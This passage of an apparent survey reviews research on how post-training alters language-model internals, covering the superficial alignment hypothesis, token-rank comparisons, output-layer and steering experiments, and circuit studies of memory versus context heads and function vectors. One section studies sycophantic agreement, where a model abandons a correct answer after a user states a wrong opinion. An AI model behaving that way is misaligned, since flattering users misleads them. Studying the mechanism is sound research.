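In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure both kinds of difference during fine-tuning. Their "circuit distance" adds up how much each edge's effect has changed since the start. Their "circuit stability" is the rank correlation between the edge effects found on two random subsets of the data. A large distance with high stability suggests that the circuit has moved to other components. If the stability is low instead, they infer that the model is still reorganising the mechanism. But low stability could also come from a noisy search method, in which case part of the distance would be noise too.

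Training also adds variation, because running the same recipe twice produces different models. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated short LoRA training runs on Qwen3-1.7B with different random seeds. They recorded which pairs of features were active together in each model and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. They measured the distance between two models as one minus the overlap between their lists of pairs.

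| Training, 29 steps | Distance between two runs | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.034 to 0.038 | 0.057 to 0.062 |
| DPO | 0.030 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.036 |

The models trained with SFT were clearly further from the base model than from each other. For DPO the two distances were nearly the same, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the method from variation between runs. Even the SFT result doesn't establish that a mechanism changed, because the training runs were small and features that are active together need not affect each other. But most comparisons of a base model with its assistant use only one training run, so they can't show which differences would appear again in a second run.

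## The argument that post-training changes only the choice of words

The superficial alignment hypothesis supports the idea that post-training only reweights outputs. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in *LIMA* (2023) after making a good assistant with only about 1,000 example answers.

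The hypothesis is about what a model learns at each stage, not about where in the network the change is. An argument for output reweighting needs more steps:

1. At most positions in an answer, the base model and the post-trained model rank the same token first.
2. The positions where they differ mostly involve style and come early in the answer.
3. A change to the output scores alone can make a base model follow instructions.
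4. So post-training leaves the processing of the prompt unchanged.

The first three claims are mostly right, though each needs qualifying. The fourth doesn't follow from them, and the experiments that test it directly mostly count against it.

### How often the models agree

The first two claims come from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They compared three pairs of seven-billion-parameter models: Llama 2 with its chat version, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had gone through SFT only, and Llama 2's chat version had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The comparison works as follows:

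1. The post-trained model answers a question, always picking its most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model reads the question and the answer so far.
3. The base model ranks all possible next tokens, and the researchers look up the rank of the token that the post-trained model picked.

For Llama 2 and its chat version, over 1,000 questions, the positions divided like this:

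| Class | Rank in the base model | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | First | 77.7% |
| Marginal | Second or third | 14.5% |
| Shifted | Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

The shifted share was also below 8% in the other two pairs. Most words that conveyed knowledge were at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, these included "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length.

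Agreement of 77.7% still leaves about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer where the base model would have picked a different token. Those differences may not be simple, either. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

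A more serious problem is that the base model never has to start the answer, because in step 2 it reads text that the post-trained model has already written. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a base model may not answer at all on its own, but they report that the prefix "Thank you for asking! The" is enough to make it answer fluently. They reasonably take this as evidence that the base model already had the knowledge. But the 77.7% measures how well a base model continues an assistant's answer, not how it responds to the prompt. Attention heads can read the earlier answer tokens, so those tokens could make up for differences in how the two models processed the question.

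Comparing only the top-ranked token also hides changes in probability. Suppose a user asks for a coin flip that comes up heads 60% of the time. If the base model gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 and the post-trained model gives it 0.99, the position counts as unshifted, though the post-trained model can no longer do the task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a change of this kind in Qwen2.5. It measures the distance between the requested probabilities and the model's, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). As the researchers scaled the instruction-tuning update from zero to full strength, the average distance rose from 0.198 to 0.519.

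### A few tokens can matter a great deal

Models trained to reason with RLVR can differ from their base models at even fewer positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions, SimpleRL and DAPO, on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The team compared token probabilities, not just top tokens. The difference was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, whose training recipe constrains the model less. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports the same contrast using Lin and colleagues' three classes. After SFT on reasoning data, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, while a reinforcement learning method called GRPO caused smaller shifts.

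The Qwen team then tested how much these few positions matter. They let one model write the answer but took the next token from the other model wherever the two differed by more than a threshold. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Model writing the answer | Tokens taken from | Share of tokens (number per answer) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% (38) | 8% | over 25% |
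| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% (29) | 26% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% (280) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% (173) | 45% | under 8.5% |

So changing a few tokens can account for nearly all of the difference in accuracy. Most of the base model's tokens that made the answers wrong looked like sensible alternatives.

These results partly support the superficial view, because training mostly promoted words that were already likely under the base model. Even at the positions where the models differed most, the RLVR model's top-ranked word was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

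But the experiment runs both complete models at every position, first to find where they differ and then to choose the word. Every layer of the RLVR model contributes to each inserted token, so the small number of tokens doesn't show which layers changed. The choice of positions also matters. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), by the same team, reports that replacing about 10% of a base model's tokens matched the RLVR model's accuracy when the replaced tokens were ones that RLVR had made much less likely. Replacing tokens at random improved accuracy far more slowly.

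### Style words and where they come

Lin and colleagues found that the shifted tokens were often words such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", along with greetings, apologies and safety warnings. The base and post-trained models also agreed more as the answer went on. From about the fifth token, the post-trained model's choice ranked, on average, better than fifth among the base model's predictions.

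Some of this convergence may have little to do with post-training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measured how many plausible continuations a model has at each point in a text. The number shrank as the text grew longer, both in Llama 3 70B and in its instruction-tuned version. When both models have few plausible next words, their predictions have less room to differ.

The pattern also breaks down in reasoning models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter ones. The share of tokens on which they disagreed fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose again and stayed around 0.3. The disagreements were still stylistic, concentrated at the beginnings of sentences on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The large difference in size between the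 models may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with similar training agreed with the large one much more closely throughout.

Even the choice of a stylistic word can depend on what the user asked for. A model might begin its answer with "Sure" if the request is for a recipe and "I'm sorry" if it is for malware, and it has to process the request to tell the difference. A list of shifted words can't show whether post-training changed that processing or only the score of "sorry".

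### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues tested how little it takes to make a base model follow instructions. They first tuned Llama-2-7B in the normal way, on LIMA's 1,030 pairs of instructions and answers. They then adapted the same base model in more limited ways and had a language model judge each adapted model's answers against those of the normally tuned model. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

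| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on the answers without the instructions | 43.3% |
| Three hand-written rules for output scores | 24.4% |
| Training only on poems and their titles | 22.9% |
| Training only on chess games | 2.1% |

The answer-only model did nearly as well as the model trained on instructions paired with answers, although it never saw which answer belonged to which instruction. Answer-only training gave almost the same result with an early OLMo model (43.7%, against 4.7% for its base). OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, so hidden instruction training is unlikely to explain the result.

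Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models can already match answers to instructions. To test this, they gave each model an instruction and compared the probability of the right answer with that of an answer to a different instruction. The right answer was more probable 80.4% of the time in the base model and 77.4% in the instruction-tuned model, so tuning did not improve this ability. The base model fails to answer because it gives other kinds of text an even higher probability.

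For example, suppose a base model is given a request for a tiramisu recipe, and it assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to the recipe, 10⁻²⁵ to an unrelated poem and 10⁻¹⁰ to a second request. Training that makes all answer-like text a trillion times more probable would raise the recipe to 10⁻⁸ and the poem to 10⁻¹³. The recipe would become the most probable of the three, even though the training taught the model nothing about tiramisu or about which answer fits which request.

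This is good evidence that post-training doesn't have to teach a model to connect instructions with answers. But answer-only training updated every weight in the network, so the result isn't evidence that only the output scores changed.

### Three rules for the output

The hand-written rules do change only the output scores. They give each token *w* a score *r* and combine it with the base model's probability:

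$$p(w\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,e^{\,r(w,x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and the answer so far. In a web article also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt gives the scores:

1. The token that ends the answer gains steadily, up to 15 points at the 250th token.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed change. For example, "<", which begins the markers of the chat format, loses 4 points.
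3. Every token already used in the answer loses 1.5 points.

Losing 4 points multiplies a token's probability by *e*⁻⁴, or about 0.018, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If the base model gives "<" a probability of 50% and "Kickball" 10%, the second rule lowers "<" to about 2% and raises "Kickball" to about 20%.

None of the rules depends on the instruction, so anything in the answer that fits the instruction comes from the base model's processing. Removing any one of the rules lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%. The results show that changing only the output scores can produce some instruction following.

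However, the rules leave much of the difference unexplained. They won only 24.4% of comparisons, and against a model trained on just 1,030 examples, not a fully trained assistant. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of the answers and thought only one was really good. Training on poems gave a similar win rate, but Hewitt thinks such narrow training probably doesn't teach a model these rules.

### Replacing the output layer

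Three rules are a crude form of output reweighting, so their failures may be weak evidence about what a better version could do. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested a less crude version in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze every layer of a base model and trained only a correction to the unembedding, its output layer, to imitate the chat model's probabilities on the same text. The correction is limited to the output layer, but it is still large, with about 131 million entries for Llama-2-7B.

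| Test | Base model | With new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

Output reweighting reproduced the chat model's scores on the safety tests but closed only about half of the gap on mathematics. In one example, the model with the new output layer set out a bakery bill step by step, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. An output layer can make a model write in steps, but it can only use what the earlier layers have computed, and here they had presumably not computed the right sum.

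The safety result also shows only what an output layer could do. The real chat model may avoid harmful answers by a different mechanism.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a single vector added to the residual stream after the last layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning on this vector alone closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and the fully trained model. The vector mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's effect.

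This is probably the best evidence for the view that post-training changes only the choice of words, but it doesn't generalise well. The same experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors at earlier layers also worked differently from the one at the last layer. In the Qwen model, the earlier-layer vectors changed the final vector in similar ways (cosine similarity of at least 0.75), but the similarity between their effects and the last-layer vector's effect was only about 0.21.

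### Nudging a base model

A base model can also do much better without any change to its weights or scores if another model supplies a few of its words. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a large base model write until the probability of its top choice fell below a fixed threshold. A small post-trained model then supplied the next word, and the base model continued. With a threshold of 0.5, this rule caught more than 80% of the shifted positions while flagging only 11% of all positions. The base model's uncertainty therefore predicts fairly well where the models differ, which answers part of the chess objection.

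| Average score on 11 benchmarks | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Small post-trained model | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| The two together | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Large post-trained model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

The pairs roughly matched the large post-trained models, although Fei and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best results for each model family. So the large base models had most of the ability these benchmarks require. But the small model also processes the prompt, using post-trained weights in all of its layers. If post-training improved how it processes instructions, the base model gets some of that improvement through the small model's words.

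### Why the same words don't imply the same processing

Every layer contributes to a token's score. Suppose a base model scores "The" at 5.1 and "Here" at 5.0. Adding 0.2 to "Here" changes the top word, and that 0.2 could come from the unembedding, from an MLP near the end or from a head in the third layer that reads the prompt differently. A circuit can also change without changing the top word. Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" both through Texas and by a direct link from Dallas, and a model that had lost one of these routes might still rank "Austin" first.

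Evidence rules out the most literal version of the argument, in which only the output matrix changes. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares the main directions in this matrix before and after instruction tuning. They changed substantially in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Gemma-2-2B they are virtually identical, so the change in that model's behaviour must come from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found that post-training changed the MLP weights more than the attention weights in three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, but this finding shows that training altered the layers themselves.

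*The Convergence Gap* (2026) tracks how a prediction develops across layers by converting the vector at each layer into next-token probabilities and measuring how far they are from the model's final ones. It compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on identical text. The tuned versions' predictions get close to their final form in later layers than the base models' do. The study also compares positions where the two versions were about equally confident, because a difference in confidence could otherwise produce this gap. Two models can therefore predict the same word even though the prediction develops differently across their layers.

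Researchers who defend the superficial alignment hypothesis often mean something else by "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches a score of δ on a task *T*, given a model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

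In this sense, the hypothesis claims that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be very complex without the model. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a paragraph, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to solve 72.2% of school mathematics problems. Before adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. The experiment can only show that a short program exists, because nobody can compute the minimum length.

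This supports the claim that pretraining supplies most of the ability, but not the claim that post-training only reweights the output, because a short program doesn't have to act on the output. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, and a prompt changes what attention heads read in every layer. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried training only the output layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the programs were neither short nor accurate.

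### Where the change is in the prompt

A direct test of the fourth claim requires exchanging parts of the base and post-trained models while they process a prompt. Zhou's experiment with early and late layers suggested that post-training changes earlier processing, and Gupta and colleagues found one such change in the middle layers by swapping attention. Laubrock, using six base models and their post-trained versions, provides evidence about which part of the prompt is involved.

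In one task, the models judged whether statements were true, including negated ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, identified true statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, so they encoded which statements were true but didn't use that information in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version (base or post-trained) with the upper layers of the other and found that the correction depended on weights in the middle layers, not on the output stage.

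Laubrock also swapped internal vectors between the versions at chosen positions. By the middle of the network, the improvement came from the positions after the statement, which hold the question and the cue for an answer. In earlier layers, the vectors at the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested this way.

Post-training doesn't always help. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, their answers became less accurate on average, though probes could still tell the texts apart. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, this happened during SFT, and the layer swaps traced it to the early layers. (Other researchers can't repeat this part, because the texts are private.)

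Laubrock regards the results on how models represent the text as largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. The fourth claim is therefore close to right about the passage a model has to judge, but it is wrong about the question that follows. That question is also part of the prompt, and the post-trained models were processing it differently well before the final layers.

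## The same heads at a different strength

Four studies of different tasks suggest that training causes gating, a change in how strongly a model's existing components act. In each study, most of the heads that mattered before training still mattered afterwards. The evidence that their strength changed is less direct.

### Which box holds the apple

The oldest of the four is the study of boxes by Prakash and colleagues. Each prompt puts seven objects in seven boxes with random letters and then asks about one of them: "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ... Box F contains the". Choosing among the objects at random would be right 14% of the time. In Llama-7B, the circuit finds the answer in four steps:

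1. At the first "F", five "structure reader" heads collect information about that part of the sentence.
2. At the second "F", 20 "position detector" heads work out where in the list the right object is.
3. At the final "the", seven "position transmitter" heads bring in that position.
4. Also at "the", 40 "value fetcher" heads use the position in their queries, attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.

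The heads in steps 2 and 3 mostly pass on a position in the list rather than the name of the box or object. Prakash and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with those from a second prompt that had different boxes and objects. If the answer to the second prompt was third in its list, the model often answered the original prompt with the third object in the original list. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because the only evidence for it is where they attend.

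Prakash and colleagues tested three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. They measured each model's accuracy with all its heads, and again with only one circuit's heads intact.

| Model | Further training | All heads | 72 heads found in Llama-7B | 175 heads found in Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
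| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The last column helps show whether arithmetic training added new heads to the circuit. Keeping only the 175 heads found in Goat raised untuned Llama-7B's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.77, about two thirds of the way to Goat's. Many of the heads that look new in Goat could therefore probably already help with the task in the base model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of Llama-7B's other heads make the right answer less likely, which would explain why removing them helps. The circuits differ in size partly because the search started with 90 candidate heads in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat.

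The paper's description of Goat's circuit as roughly a superset of the original overstates the match. When heads are compared group by group, Goat's circuit has 54 of the original 72. Five of the missing value fetchers appear among Goat's position transmitters, so either these heads changed function or the search doesn't separate the two groups cleanly.

To find where the gain arises, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the arithmetic-tuned models into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the tuned models' accuracy. This is weak evidence that the gain arises in those heads, because they write the answer itself, and a better model's outputs will contain a better answer whatever made the model better. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially, even though Llama-7B's own value fetchers then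 had to use another model's signal. The tuned models therefore seem to send the position in the form the base model already uses, but more clearly, and part of the gain arises before the value fetchers act.

These results are weaker evidence about assistants than about arithmetic training. Vicuna, the only one of the three fine-tuned models trained on conversations, was hardly better at the task than Llama-7B, so there was almost no gain to explain.

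### Memory heads and context heads

Preferring a stored fact to a false statement in the prompt is closer to what people want from an assistant. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" In GPT-2 XL, information about the question first reaches the last token. In later layers, some heads then retrieve "Paris" from what the model has learned about France, while others copy "Rome" from the prompt. Jin and colleagues named the first group memory heads and the second context heads.

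They scored each head by path patching, using a second prompt with a meaningless placeholder where "Rome" had been. A head is a context head if swapping in its output from the second prompt lowers the lead of "Rome" over "Paris". When they removed the top context heads from GPT-2 XL, the share of answers from memory rose from 59% to 98%. Removing the top memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 41% to 69%.

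But a head's role can depend on the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, looked at the four context heads in Gemma-2b that were most influential on short false statements. On longer passages that argued for the false answer, two of the four had the opposite effect. "Context head" therefore describes what a head does on a type of prompt, and finding the same heads before and after training doesn't guarantee that their roles are the same.

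### A false sentence and a false passage

Pandere and colleagues used Li and colleagues' prompts to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The terse prompts state a falsehood once, as in the earlier example about Messi. The coherent prompts add invented evidence, such as a government website that lists Tokyo as the capital of Russia. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model repeated the falsehood, and how much the two models in each pair overlap in their top heads and in their top edges.

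| Model | Terse: base → tuned | Coherent: base → tuned | Head overlap | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.675 → 0.263 | 0.983 → 0.954 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.645 → 0.220 | 1.000 → 0.878 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.870 → 0.369 | 0.997 → 0.992 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Tuning made models in all three families treat users' terse statements as true less often, even though it trained them to follow users. The important heads stayed in the upper half of the network, and the median layer of the top heads moved by at most two layers in each pair. Edges overlapped less than heads, as other researchers have also found in arithmetic circuits.

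Pandere and colleagues then suppressed the top five context heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The share of terse falsehoods that the base models repeated fell by 0.31 in Llama, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. Suppressing random sets of five heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average. The share fell by only 0.10, 0.12 and 0.34 in the tuned models, but these models repeated fewer falsehoods to begin with. Relative to each model's starting rate, the falls were similar, at 46%, 64% and 95% in the base models and 38%, 55% and 92% in the tuned ones. This similarity is probably the study's best evidence that tuned models still rely on the same mechanism.

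Backup components, which respond when others are ablated, could account for some of the remaining difference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that base models already have them, and that instruction tuning strengthens their response in Qwen and Mistral. Ablation could therefore understate a head's importance more in a tuned model than in its base model.

Pandere and colleagues also suppressed the memory heads and strengthened both groups. The effect was in the predicted direction in all 36 tests, but the tests aren't independent, because each model's results come from changing the same two groups of heads in three ways. Changing the memory heads had smaller effects. In Llama, suppressing them had no more effect than suppressing the most extreme of ten random sets of heads.

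The Llama results also show that a list of top heads can leave out much of what produces a behavior. Without its top five context heads, the base model kept more than half of its tendency to repeat terse falsehoods. Weaker heads, MLPs or backups must produce what remained, and post-training could have changed those considerably without affecting the overlap between top-ten lists.

Nor do the lists show that the heads' strength changed. Pandere and colleagues did give each head a score for its role, based on how much it favours the answer in the prompt (*c*) and the remembered answer (*m*):

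$$S=\frac{c-m}{|c|+|m|}$$

A score of 1 means a pure context head and −1 a pure memory head. Only two or three heads in each family switched type after tuning, and the average score barely changed. This is good evidence that heads kept their roles, but the score can't detect a loss of strength. If a head adds 4 points to the false answer and 1 to the remembered one, its score is 0.6, and it stays 0.6 if tuning halves both contributions. Patching activations between the two models would be a more direct test, which Pandere and colleagues leave to future work.

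It's also unclear why tuning has almost no effect for coherent passages. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept bare contradictions, but not claims that come with evidence. If the context heads now act less only when evidence is missing, that would be a trigger change. But a uniform loss of strength could produce the same result. Suppose the false answer leads by 2 points after a terse statement and by 8 after a passage. If tuning takes 3 points from the context heads' contribution in both cases, the leads become −1 and 5, and only the answer to the terse prompt changes.

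The coherent passages differ from the terse prompts in more than evidence. They repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question in a question-and-answer format, so repetition or format could explain part of the result. Comparing the top heads doesn't identify the cause, because those of the base and tuned models overlapped by 0.67 to 1.00 on the coherent passages as well. Pandere and colleagues compared edges only on the terse prompts.

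Other features of the design limit how far the result generalises. Facts about athletes and their sports make up 61% to 70% of the prompts. The tuned models received every prompt as plain text, without their chat template. This keeps the comparison with the base models fair, but it isn't how people use an assistant. All the models have 3 or 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

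### One direction, nine training runs

Training can also make a model favor the prompt over its memory. For example, a system that answers from retrieved documents should follow them even when they contradict what the model remembers. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained nine models from the same checkpoint, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and measured how often each followed the prompt rather than its memory. Each prompt contradicted one of 1,089 facts that the starting model knew. The rates below exclude answers that gave neither the prompt's version nor the remembered one.

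| Training | Rate of following the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.558 |
| Reinforcement learning, five versions | 0.563 to 0.595 |
| SFT without contradictions | 0.583 |
| SFT on a mixture that includes contradictions | 0.602 |
| SFT mostly on contradictions | 0.620 |
| DPO, preferring answers from the prompt | 0.646 |

On questions like those in its training data, the DPO model improved far more, from 0.586 to 0.964. The models trained with reinforcement learning got better at answering ordinary questions, but only one of the five runs rewarded the model for following a prompt that contradicted its memory.

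Gupta and Gupta removed each of the 336 heads in turn, in the starting model and six of the trained ones, to find the eight that mattered most in each model. Each of the six shared seven or eight of its top heads with the starting model. As a control, they ran the same search on a task that required only recalling facts, and none of its top eight heads was on the list for contradictions. Removing the heads on that list lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on the contradiction task and by 0.35 on the recall task, so the overlap doesn't come from a few heads that matter for everything.

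They also looked for a single direction in the residual stream that controls the choice. At layer 21 of 28, they averaged the starting model's vectors *x* at the last position over the prompts where it followed the context, and subtracted the average over the prompts where it answered from memory:

$$d=\text{average}(x\mid\text{follows prompt})-\text{average}(x\mid\text{follows memory})$$

While a model writes its answer, a researcher can add or subtract a multiple of *d* from the stream at that layer. Gupta and Gupta computed *d* before any of the nine training runs, so it can't contain anything the runs added. They compared its effect with that of random directions of the same length.

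Subtracting *d* lowered the share of questions on which the DPO model followed the prompt to 0.425, compared with 0.701 for random directions, and to 0.267, compared with 0.672, in the model trained with SFT mostly on contradictions. It also had a significant effect on DPO models built from Qwen 3B, Qwen 7B and Llama 3B, though in Llama it worked at layer 15 but not layer 21.

Adding *d* to the starting model should reproduce some of the training's effect if the training mainly strengthened this direction. On a set of 137 questions, the starting model followed the prompt in 0.467 of cases and the DPO model in 0.759. With *d* added, the starting model reached 0.569, so the direction recovered

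$$\frac{0.569-0.467}{0.759-0.467}=35\%$$

of DPO's gain. A larger dose recovered 40%, but it changed the model's next-token probabilities by more than the limit Gupta and Gupta had adopted for side effects. The 35% amounts to 14 questions, compared with 40 for DPO.

Adding *d* gives better evidence for gating than subtracting it. If the choice between prompt and memory passes through *d* in the starting model, then removing *d* should disrupt that choice after almost any training, including training that built a new mechanism earlier in the network. Subtracting *d* also made the DPO model more likely to give neither answer (41% of cases, compared with 27% for random directions). Adding *d* shows that the starting model could already follow the prompt more often if something strengthened this signal. But about two thirds of DPO's gain remains unexplained, and tests of one direction and eight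 heads can't rule out that new components produce it.

DPO also left the direction *d* nearly unchanged. Gupta and Gupta recomputed it at five points during training, and its cosine similarity with the original never fell below 0.968. By the first point, a fifth of the way through training, the model already followed the prompt at a rate of 0.932, up from 0.577.

A more basic limitation is that the starting checkpoint had already been instruction-tuned, so "pre-existing" in the title means only that the mechanism existed before these nine runs. An earlier stage of post-training, rather than pretraining, could have built the heads and the direction that the later stages strengthened.

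### Opinions that the user states

The fourth study, *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), does include a base model. It uses multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The researchers wanted to separate the heads that register the opinion from those that produce whichever answer the model gives.

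For this, they used three versions of each question. The plain version contains no opinion, and the second adds an incorrect opinion. The third also contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the right answer and a wrong answer, so the model should change its letter to keep giving the right answer. They then copied each head's output at the last position from the plain version into the other two.

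In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards affected the answer whether or not the prompt contained an opinion, so Chen and colleagues call them answer retrieval heads. A smaller group in earlier layers affected the answer only when there was an opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of these "opinion heads" reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions.

The opinion heads don't simply copy a letter. When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of giving its letter, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four were. (Later experiments on hints in multiple-choice questions examine how such heads respond to different cues.)

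Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The base model and the assistant shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest answer retrieval heads. The average effect of the assistant's ten strongest opinion heads was 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The averages for the answer retrieval heads were almost identical, at about 0.12. Post-training therefore seems to have amplified the part of the circuit that carries the opinion without changing the part that retrieves the answer.

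Each effect is a fraction of the total change that the opinion causes in that model, so a head's effect may have more than doubled because the head writes a stronger signal or because the opinion has less effect through other routes.

Chen and colleagues also chose the ten heads by their strength in the assistant, which favours heads whose measured effect there is high partly by chance. A regression over all the early heads avoids this problem and gives a smaller increase, with a head's effect in the assistant rising by 1.33 units for each unit of its effect in the base model. But noise in the base model's measurements would lower this figure, so the true increase could be larger.

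The prompts also differed, since the base model read plain text while the assistant kept its chat template. Both saw the opinion as a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", because "I believe" may not clearly refer to the user in text without a template. Some of the amplification could still come from the template rather than the weights. But the answer retrieval heads faced the same difference in format and hardly changed, so the template would have to affect the opinion heads in particular. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only one pair of models and didn't test which stage of post-training was responsible.

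## How instructions and hints in a prompt select a circuit, before and after post-training

Other parts of a prompt besides the user's opinion can redirect a model. Given the word "hot", a model should answer "cold" if the task is to give the opposite and "chaud" if the task is to translate into French. The model has to identify the task from the rest of the prompt and move that information to the position where it scores the answer. Post-training could change either step.

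### A task shown by examples

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that never state the task and only show it, as in "big: small, fast: slow, hot:". They looked for the heads that carry the task to the last position:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
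3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average the rise over many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages.

In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept ten. These are the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt later compared with induction heads. If *A* is the set of chosen heads and *ā* is a head's average output on task *t*, the function vector for the task is

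$$v_t=\sum_{h\in A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues then gave GPT-J a single word with no examples. Over six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples, it was right 5.5% of the time. Adding the task's function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers raised this to 57.5%. The vectors also worked inside ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the rate of antonyms from 0.3% to 67.7%.

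A function vector selects a circuit in the sense that it specifies the task, which later layers then carry out. It has little effect when added in the late layers, so it doesn't contain the answer.

A model seems to assemble this vector only just before using it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted vectors from other tokens in the prompt and found that effective ones mostly came from the colons, where the answer comes next.

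### A task stated in words

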